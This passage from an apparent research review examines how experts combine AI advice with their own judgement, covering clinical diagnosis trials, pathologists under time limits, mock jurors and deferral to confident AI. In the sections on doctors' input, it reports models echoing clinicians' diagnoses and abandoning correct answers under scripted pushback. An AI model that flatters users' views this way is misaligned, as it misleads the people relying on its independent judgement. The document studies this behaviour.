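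The figures for tone are hard to reconcile. Changing 0.74% of the labels can remove disagreement between two annotators on at most about 1.5% of the remarks. That is enough to raise agreement from 0.76 to 0.98 only if more than 95% of the remarks had the same label, in which case a few remarks determined the score.

Hiding the label may not have hidden the answer either, because an analysis that points out an indirect complaint in a remark makes it fairly obvious that the model labeled the remark negative. In a disagreement between an expert and an AI, the reasons would often reveal the AI's answer in the same way. Withholding the answer might still make the expert examine the evidence first, but an experiment would need independently established right answers to show whether that improves decisions.

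## Doctors given a written comparison of their diagnosis and the AI's

Most of the experiments so far left experts to work out for themselves where the AI's answer differed from their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instead customised OpenAI's GPT-4 to write out where its diagnosis and the doctor's agreed and differed, and to comment on both. Their randomised trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American doctors (39 residents and 31 fully trained), nearly all of them in internal medicine.

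The trial gave experts written reasons and a time limit, but the researchers don't describe the AI giving a confidence figure. The AI ranked its diagnoses by likelihood, which doesn't show how much more likely the first was than the second. Everett and colleagues mention calibrated confidence only as something that future systems might share.

### What the doctors did and saw

Each doctor had one hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and three next steps. The researchers told them to put quality before quantity. Because the time limit applied to the whole session, a doctor could spend longer on one case by finishing fewer.

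Doctors joined online in groups of up to five, and the researchers randomly assigned each group to one of two sequences. In the AI-first sequence, 27 doctors pasted the case into the AI at the start and could use its output throughout. In the AI-second sequence, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its output, and kept or revised what they had written.

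The AI's output in the second sequence had this structure:

1. The AI's own analysis, with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps.
2. The points on which the AI's analysis and the doctor's agreed.
3. The points on which they differed.
4. A critique of each side's reasoning.
5. An invitation to discuss the case further.

Suppose a doctor's first choice was aplastic anaemia (a failure of the bone marrow) and the AI's was pernicious anaemia (a failure to absorb vitamin B12). The comparison might list the low blood count as a point of agreement and its cause as the point of difference. It might then suggest a B12 test to tell the two apart, so a doctor with little time would know what to check first.

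The model left the comparison out in about 10% of AI-second cases, despite its instructions. In the AI-first sequence the comparison was optional.

### Higher scores in both sequences

Two physicians scored each set of answers out of 19 without knowing who or what had produced it. The baseline was the AI-second group's first answers.

| | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources | 95% range for the gain |
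|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% | | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points | 4.7 to 15 |
| AI alone | 87% | | |

The 3-point difference between the two sequences could easily be due to chance. Doctors with the AI did not score higher than the AI alone. The AI's score comes from a sample of 30 responses, and the abstract puts it at 90%, which appears to be the median. Cases took about ten and a half minutes on average with the AI first and eleven and a half with the AI second, which was also not a clear difference. When the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

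Only four of the 19 marks were for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group. The AI-second group improved on its own first answers by 14.9 percentage points, or about 0.6 of a mark. Its total gain across all 19 marks was about 1.3, so roughly half came from better lists of diagnoses and evidence rather than better decisions.

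The AI-second group's score for these decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Since 61 first answers already had full marks, only 86 could improve, and 60% of those did. This is hard to compare with the 10% of wrong answers that the dermatologists in the second section corrected, because a doctor here could gain a mark just by adding a test from the AI's list. Everett and colleagues don't break the results down by whether the AI was right, so we can't calculate the correct switching and holding rates.

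The doctors responded to what they read. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed some of their answers.

### Whether the comparison itself helped

The trial had no group that used the AI without the comparison, so the gains may come from having a capable model's answer. The AI-first results suggest this, because those doctors could skip the comparison and still did at least as well as the AI-second group. The AI-second group also looked at each case twice, which might have improved some answers even without the AI.

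The nearest available comparison is an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, in which doctors used ordinary GPT-4. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy*, their median score was 76, against 74 for doctors without it. The AI alone had a median of 92%, so those doctors had access to good answers but mostly failed to benefit from them.

The customised system seems to have done better, but the written comparison was not the only difference between the trials. About a third of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial. Poor prompting was also one suspected reason for the earlier result, and in the later trial a facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case. To isolate the effect of the comparison, researchers would have to give two randomly assigned groups the same AI analysis and show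 only one group the points of agreement and difference.

### How the doctor's answers changed the AI's

The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that it often didn't. They compared the AI's answers in 29 cases from each sequence with doctors' first answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, full overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

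The points of agreement in the comparison therefore came partly from the AI copying the doctor's ideas. The odds formula in the first section gives weight to the AI's answer because it rests on separate evidence, so an answer copied from the doctor should get no weight. Copying can also hide a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how doctors' answers affected GPT-4o's by running 92 of the trial's submissions through it 20 times each. For the 25 submissions in which the doctor had missed the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o listed it in 96% of runs when given only the case, but in 61% when also given the doctor's answers. Nine-tenths of that drop came from one of the six cases, where the rate fell from 90% to 2%.

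Doctors' mistakes influenced newer models less. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, in 21 configurations, on 61 published case records. A doctor's list that lacked the correct diagnosis made GPT-4o 30 percentage points less likely to include it, but the average drop was 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's was almost zero. GPT-5 without reasoning had a 10-point drop, which disappeared when the doctor's notes began with a statement of low confidence.

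Lopez and colleagues then simulated an argument. If a model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, a scripted doctor argued for the right one. If it had chosen the right one, the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. The results show how much a doctor can learn from winning such an argument:

odds that the doctor is right, after the AI switches = odds before × (switching rate when the doctor is right ÷ switching rate when the doctor is wrong)

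| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Odds that the doctor is right multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 94% | 75% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |

(The last column is a calculation from the published rates and ignores cases in which both sides are wrong.)

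A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to change its diagnosis learns almost nothing about which diagnosis is right. When GPT-5 with reasoning switches to the doctor's diagnosis, that is real evidence for it, but GPT-5 rarely switches. It kept about three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses when given a correct argument against them, so its refusal to switch multiplies the odds in favour of its own diagnosis by only about 1.3.

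Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to get the AI's answer before entering their own if the model tends to conform to the user's view. This keeps the doctor's answer from influencing the AI's, but the doctor then sees the AI's answer first, and Everett and colleagues suspect that this makes the AI more persuasive. The software could avoid both problems by running the AI on the case alone and withholding its answer until the doctor has given one. The comparison would still need a model that had seen both answers, but the AI's original diagnosis would remain on the screen as a check.

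### Settling the matter between human experts

A doctor could also bring in another person. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied how experts resolve disagreements with one another without an AI's advice. Thirty-six experts adjudicated 4,543 cases, in each case assigning a segment of an overnight sleep recording to one of five sleep stages. Two experts working independently typically agree on only about 83% of such segments.

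Experts first classified the recording independently. They then reviewed it one at a time in an online system, where they could contest each other's answers over several rounds. They had to tie their reasons to particular rules in the official guidelines and to the evidence for each rule. The system hid who had given which answer, because in trial meetings the group had sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert.

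Some disagreements in those meetings arose because experts had set up their viewing software differently, not because of their reasoning. Once they adjusted the software, they agreed without further argument. A written comparison of two diagnoses would reveal this kind of cause only if it also recorded what each side had looked at.

Adjudication led to significant revisions in measurements that matter for treatment, although some disagreements persisted. In the first trial meeting, three sleep technologists spent 106 minutes on a selection of disagreements, or more than five hours of expert time in total. The online version removed the need to meet, but each expert still had to go through the recording again. Adjudication is therefore better suited to preparing reference answers than to making decisions within a few minutes.

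### A second person to break the tie

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without AI advice, so nobody has to weigh the AI's confidence or reasons.

The researchers tested this on existing data from ten experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, ranging from specialists to laypeople. The tasks included skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists, colonoscopy, and the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues described in the second section. For every case, the researchers paired the answers of people who had worked alone and calculated the decision the tree would have produced. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45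 percentage points overall.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right if the first person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Right if a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In this report's terms, people given AI advice had a correct switching rate of 34% and a correct holding rate of 80%. They mostly stuck with their first answer, as the dermatologists did. A second person has no first answer to defend, so the tree leads to the AI's right answer far more often. It also leads to a wrong answer more often when the AI is wrong, because the second person often makes the same mistake as the AI.

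At these rates, the first person would be right in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements per 100 cases, and a second person in about 21. Always adopting the AI's answer would also give 21 right answers, so on average the second person added little accuracy beyond the AI alone, though a person still approved each decision. The second person would add more if people and the AI made independent errors. In the first section's 90/80 example, the tree would get 93 of 100 cases right, and the AI alone would get 90.

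Four of the datasets also included AI advice with explanations, in 16 different forms. The tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that beat it all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so they were poor tiebreakers. Explanations did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Among dermatologists, explanations did no better than plain advice, while the tree did 3 points better.

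Using the tree requires a second expert in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Because most cases don't need one, Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to a senior specialist. The tree did slightly worse than ordinary AI advice when the tiebreaker was from the least accurate third. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to find someone. The doctor choosing an antibiotic in the first section might get a colleague's independent view within minutes during the day, but perhaps not at night.

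### A legal reason to agree with the AI

Doctors may also yield to an AI to protect themselves legally. In November, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a story for the news site Axios, that disagreeing with an AI can make a malpractice case harder to defend. The story draws on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein and colleagues.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the case involved no AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and 73% when the AI had found it. In the other, which concerned a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the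 patient when the AI had found the cancer, compared with about 65% when the AI had missed it or the case involved no AI.

Information about the AI's errors made jurors more lenient. Some of those who heard that the AI had also missed the bleeding were told its false omission rate, the share of scans it marks as clear that contain a problem. Only 34% of this group sided with the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). A confidence figure saved with the case might similarly help a doctor who had overruled an AI at 55% confidence and hurt one who had overruled it at 95%, but the experiments did not test this.

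The order of work also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a second experiment, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors and the same brain scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Doctors who want to limit their liability therefore have a reason to record an independent first answer, even though the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial made better final decisions when the AI went first. A second reading also takes time that a doctor under a deadline may not have.

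The jurors read short written scenarios and decided without the detail or deliberation of a real trial. They also judged only radiologists who had missed something, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. Such a doctor would usually order another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed finding. If doctors respond to that difference in legal risk, they will accept more of the AI's warnings whether or not those are right, much as they would if the AI's reasons were persuasive but uninformative.

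None of this evidence measures how often doctors defer to an AI for legal reasons. Participants in the experiments on confidence figures and reasons could not be sued for wrongly overruling the AI, so those studies may understate how readily doctors would accept an AI's warning in practice. Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents and that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients.

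## Experiments that changed the time allowed

The contract reviewers and the innovation judges each had a fixed time limit, but three other studies varied the time allowed. One tested pathology experts, who saw a simple kind of rationale but no confidence figure. The other two tested laypeople; one showed them reasons and the other showed them confidence labels.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

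Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the test is unreliable if there are too few. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

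Ten seconds is very short, but pathologists normally make this estimate at a glance. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) calculated that entering an answer would take about seven seconds, then set the limit at ten, the average time of the fastest person in a pilot. The image and the AI's output blurred after three-quarters of the time, but experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

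The AI was an image-recognition network that counted tumour cells and other cells. It showed its percentage, one typical example of each kind of cell, and coloured dots on the cells it had detected, which the expert could switch on or off. It did not show a confidence figure. Experts saw the example cells whenever they had the AI's help, so the study can't show whether this rationale helped or harmed them under time pressure. The network was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

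The table shows how far the experts' estimates were from the true share of tumour cells, on average, in percentage points.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

Experts were more accurate with the AI, but practice may account for some of the improvement, because everyone had the AI in the second round, on images they had already seen. The time limit added 1.7 points of error when experts worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI, which is weak evidence that the AI reduced the effect of the limit. If the AI made no difference to that effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance almost half the time (p = 0.46). It is also uncertain whether the limit harmed experts who worked alone, because that result only just reached significance (p = 0.045) in a test for a decline alone, which is easier to pass than a test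 for a change in either direction.

### The same number of overturned answers, with larger errors

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, also looked at a decision that depends on the estimate. One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of their 560 assisted estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average estimate still became more accurate.

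The 7% rate of negative consultations mentioned in the second section is the 38 overturned answers divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which an expert with a right first answer received wrong advice. The researchers don't give the number of such cases, so it is unknown how often experts kept their right answers in them.

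Time pressure did not change how often this happened. Of the 38 overturned answers, 19 came with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19. The researchers conclude that pressure made the harm more severe, but they did not test the difference. With only 19 estimates in each condition and widely varying errors, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

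The clearest effect of the countdown was that experts gave the AI more weight. Their weight of advice, measured on a version that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). A separate analysis estimated how much the AI's figure and the expert's own first estimate each contributed to the final estimate. Under time pressure, the AI's contribution rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

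Some of this shift may be an artefact. The first measure divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the AI's figure, ignoring direction. An expert who first says 30%, sees 50% from the AI and ends at 20% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. The experts' larger errors suggest that their unaided estimates were more erratic with ten seconds, and this would tend to raise the measure even if they gave the AI no extra weight. Erratic first estimates would distort the second analysis in the same direction.

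The shift, if it is real, is not necessarily bad. With or without the countdown, the experts stayed close to halfway between their own estimate and the AI's, which is often reasonable. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than theirs, though not as far as when it was better. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, gave the AI less weight.

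Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked whether experts preferred advice that agreed with them, looking only at estimates that ended up wrong. The AI's contribution to the final answer was 0.60 when it was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close to their own view (3.9 out of 5, against 3.2). So in a disagreement, experts give the least weight to the advice most likely to correct a serious mistake.

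The researchers report that, contrary to their expectations, time pressure weakened this preference. Their evidence is that the final estimate depended less on how far the AI had been from the expert at the start, with a coefficient of 0.56 under pressure and 0.65 without it. But an expert who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI would produce a coefficient of 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce 0.56. The coefficient may therefore have fallen only because experts under pressure gave more weight to all of the AI's advice. The researchers ran a further analysis to rule out this explanation for the preference itself, but did not repeat it for the effect of time pressure.

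They also point out that a countdown on each image creates artificial pressure. In a laboratory, pathologists feel pressed by the number of samples still waiting, and they can spend longer on a hard one if they hurry through the others.

### Logic puzzles with and without a clock

An earlier study came closer to that kind of pressure, but its participants weren't experts. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people recruited online treat as many imaginary sick aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Participants used each alien's symptoms and a set of rules to find the best medicine, which earned one point. A less effective medicine earned half a point.

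A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. As its reason, it gave an intermediate step in the rules that led to its recommendation, which was easy to check. It gave no confidence figure. One group saw the recommendation and reason from the start, and a second saw them only after giving their own answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and no help, and a fourth worked alone.

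The researchers randomly chose half of the 316 participants to work under time pressure. These people saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. They could take longer, but the countdown then turned red and went into negative numbers.

| | Average score, no clock | Average score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Followed flawed advice, no clock | Followed flawed advice, clock |
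|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| AI from the start | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

("Flawed" advice is any recommendation other than the best medicine.)

Without time pressure, it made little difference when people saw the AI's answer. Under time pressure, those who saw it from the start were 14 seconds faster than those who answered before seeing it, and they followed flawed advice much more often. Their scores were about the same, though. Half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point, and people who follow an AI more readily probably also accept more of its best answers.

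The better arrangement depends on what the saved time is worth. At these averages, someone who saw the AI's advice from the start would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes under time pressure, compared with about 17 for someone who answered before seeing it. That difference would matter to a pharmacist with a queue of prescriptions, but a doctor with a single patient can't make up for a wrong decision by making more decisions.

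People short of time seem to favor whichever answer comes first, their own or the AI's. When the AI's answer was on the screen from the start, time pressure raised the rate at which people followed flawed advice by 18 percentage points. When people answered before seeing it, the rate rose by 8 points, which may have been due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, in which people gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, while less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. A hurried expert with a settled view may therefore be more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice.

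Time pressure can also affect how people work after it ends. In a first experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the time pressure on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked under pressure stayed fast when it stopped. Without an AI, they took 63 seconds on untimed puzzles, compared with 86 seconds in the second experiment, where people given untimed puzzles never worked under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues' experts also worked on timed and untimed images in the same session, which may have made the difference between the two look smaller than it was.

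### People who follow and people who check

Swaroop and colleagues then split participants into two equal groups by how often they had followed flawed advice. The group that followed it less often was more accurate than both the AI alone and people alone, with and without time pressure. The other group was never more accurate than both.

That is partly true by definition, since people who accept more wrong answers will have lower scores. As a better test, the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the next ten. The difference mostly held up, so following or checking seems to be a fairly stable habit. Questionnaires on personality and on enjoyment of thinking did not clearly predict which habit a person had.

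The two groups may need different help when time is short. Under time pressure, habitual followers got 55% of hard puzzles right when they saw the AI's advice from the start and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others were equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice from the start. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of the participants who got a mixture of help, so each is based on few people. Software could still learn a user's habit from a few dozen cases if it later received the correct answers.

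### Over-reliance as a saving of effort

People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. One explanation is that each further adjustment takes time and effort, so people accept some loss of accuracy and stop when the answer seems good enough. If so, giving people more time should make them better at rejecting an AI's mistakes.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict from ten facts whether a student would pass a class. A simple statistical model also gave a prediction, without confidence or reasons. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks, and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had secretly reversed the model's correct prediction.

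Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, where the model was right three-quarters of the time, they disagreed with it about 10% of the time under either limit. The extra time therefore helped them reject errors they were able to spot, without making them disagree more in general. The data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to nearly twice the one observed. The researchers had also told participants that the model was 85% accurate, when the predictions they saw were right only 58% of the time, so some of the over-reliance was reasonable given what they had been told.

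Rastogi and colleagues model anchoring by raising the odds from the AI's advice to a power. A power of 1 gives the advice its proper weight, and a higher power gives it too much. In the first section's example, an expert was 95% sure of the first answer (odds of 19 to 1) and the AI was 90% sure of another (9 to 1), so the expert should have kept their answer. If a hurried expert in effect raises the AI's odds to the power of 1.5, 9 to 1 becomes 27 to 1. That exceeds the expert's own 19 to 1, so the expert wrongly switches to the AI's answer.

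On the effort account, though, leaving some errors uncorrected can be the right choice. A check is worth making if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × value of correcting the error > value of the time the check takes

Suppose a check takes 40 seconds and reveals half of the AI's errors. In the first section's 90/80 example, the AI is wrong in 31% of disagreements, so checking 100 of them would take 67 minutes and reveal about 15 errors, or roughly one every four minutes. If the AI were right 97% of the time, it would be wrong in only 11% of disagreements, and finding each error would take about 12 minutes. An expert with other patients waiting might reasonably skip the check in the second case but not in the first.

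A good confidence figure could save time here by showing which checks are likely to be worthwhile. If the figure is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, as it was for the contract reviewers, it will lead people to skip checks they should make. A rationale could shorten the check, but the expert first has to read it.

### What reading a rationale costs

The contract researchers assumed a reading speed of 272 words a minute. At that speed, a 150-word rationale takes 33 seconds to read, which is 28% of a two-minute time limit and 73% of a 45-second one.

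| Length of rationale | Reading time | Share of 45 seconds | Share of 2 minutes | Share of 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 4 seconds | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 60 words | 13 seconds | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| 150 words | 33 seconds | 73% | 28% | 8% |
| 300 words | 66 seconds | too long | 55% | 16% |

The table covers only reading time. Opening a cited page or finding the place on a scan takes longer, and a doctor who stops to think about each sentence will read more slowly than the table assumes. But an expert can also skim, and a rationale adds no time overall if it saves at least as much as it takes to read. A 20-word note that a patient had a resistant infection last March, with a link to the result, could easily save the four seconds it takes to read. A 150-word account of the AI's reasoning has to save more than half a minute of the expert's own work, which it can hardly do if the expert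 has only 45 seconds and still needs to look at the patient's record.

Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists ten seconds, which would have been only enough time to read about 45 words. The researchers chose example cells partly because people can take in a picture quickly under stress.

A developer could therefore fit the rationale to the time available. An expert with seven minutes can read a paragraph in a small part of that time, and its accuracy matters more than its length. An expert with 45 seconds may have time only for the confidence figure and one checkable fact.

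### More time for doubtful cases

Instead of cutting the reasons to fit the time, a hospital or company could give experts more time for the cases in which the AI is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time on this principle. They assume that more time makes people more accurate when the AI's confidence is low, and does not when it is high, because there the AI is usually right and second thoughts tend to do harm. The best plan is then to give every confident case the minimum and divide what is left among the doubtful ones:

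time per doubtful case × share of doubtful cases + minimum time × share of confident cases = average time per case

For example, an expert with an hour for 20 cases has an average of three minutes for each. If the AI is unsure about five of them, the expert can spend six minutes on each of those and two on each of the rest.

The researchers tested the plan on 479 online workers, using the same task of predicting whether students would pass. The model's confidence was low in 20 of the 40 cases and high in the other 20. Participants had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each high-confidence one. The researchers withheld three of the ten facts from the model so that people would know something it didn't, as experts often do.

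| Group | Seconds per case | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone had almost no effect. Accuracy on the AI's low-confidence errors rose clearly only when participants also saw a label giving the AI's confidence as "low" or "high", which explained why they had more time. The experiment had no group that saw the labels but had the same time for every case, so the labels might have worked just as well without the extra time.

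People working without the AI got 61.8% of these cases right in 25 seconds. That was 18 points more than the best group with the AI, which had the same extended time and saw the AI's wrong answer with a warning that its confidence was low. Showing the fact-checkers a low confidence figure similarly failed to protect them from wrong verdicts. Once people have seen an answer, a warning and a few more seconds seem to undo only part of its influence.

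Overall accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than in the group with equal time. The AI was wrong with low confidence in about ten of the 40 cases, and the improvement there should have added nearly two points to the total, so small losses elsewhere cancelled most of it. The results also contradict the assumption that people with little time will go along with a confident AI. In high-confidence cases, participants who had ten seconds and no label agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the group with equal time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI. They had more time only when it was likely to be wrong and didn't know why, so it may have seemed less accurate to them than it was.

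The model in this 2020 study was right only 60% of the time, about as often as the participants, none of whom were experts. It was right in about half of the low-confidence cases and only 70% of the high-confidence ones. The method should work better with an AI whose confidence more clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

If the AI decides the cases it is confident about alone, people spend no time on them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised January 2026) treats deferral as an economic problem and tests its solution on fact-checking. The experiment ran from July to September 2024, according to its registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The participants were again laypeople recruited online. They judged whether statements based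 on Wikipedia were true, could search the web and had no time limit, but earned a bonus for each right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them a probability that each statement was true, without reasons.

The researchers first calibrated these probabilities on statements with known answers, then measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's probability. A calibrated AI that decides alone is right as often as its confidence indicates, so the best rule is to let whichever side is more accurate at each level decide. At a probability of 50%, the AI alone would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. At 81%, people who saw the figure were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "true". The AI alone was more accurate when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people were more accurate in between.

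Leaving people out of the decision would gain nothing if they always used the AI's figure sensibly. Someone who knows that a statement has an 81% chance of being true can be right 81% of the time without doing any work, and should disagree with the AI only for good reason. But the participants trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of errors came from participants combining the AI's figure badly with their own research. They attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence in that research, not to distrust of the AI.

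People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. That fits the effort account, since checking is least likely to help when a calibrated AI is certain. But some of the difference may have arisen because the statements the AI was sure about seem to have been slightly easier, even for people who didn't see its probability. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to accuracy, and hiding or blurring the AI's probability to make people work harder would not have been worthwhile.

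They then tested five ways of dividing the work with a new group of participants. The table also shows the result of leaving everything to the AI.

| Who decides | Right | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
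| The AI | 73.3% | none |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(Statements that the AI decided alone count as zero seconds.)

Deferral raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut human time by more than half, compared with letting people decide every statement with the AI's help. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements it was unsure about made no measurable difference, because a probability near 50% gives them very little information. The experiment didn't include the AI's reasons, which might have been more useful for these statements because they can point people to evidence even when the AI can't decide what it proves.

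Human work still improved accuracy. For every hundred statements, the best policy took about 33 minutes of human work and produced 1.6 more right answers than the AI alone. That is roughly 21 minutes for each additional right answer, which might be too long for a Wikipedia fact and very little for a diagnosis.

Participants in the third row of the table saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) for every statement, and they did as well as those who saw the exact figure. If that carries over to experts, a label such as "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely" would be nearly as informative to a hurried expert as a percentage, as long as each label matches how often the AI is right.

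The cut-offs of 33% and 69% apply only to these people and this task. Experts who were right 90% of the time on statements the AI gave an 81% probability should judge those statements themselves. Under deferral, experts also never see the cases assigned to the AI, so they can't disagree with it even when they would have had strong evidence that it lacked. For example, a doctor who would have been 95% sure of one diagnosis could not overrule an AI that was 90% sure of another.

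The experiment did not test how people would use the time they saved. If their total time were fixed, they could spend more of it on the doubtful cases. For example, if an expert has an average of three minutes per case and the AI decides half the cases alone, the expert can spend six minutes on each remaining case. That is enough to read a 150-word rationale and spend more than five minutes checking it.
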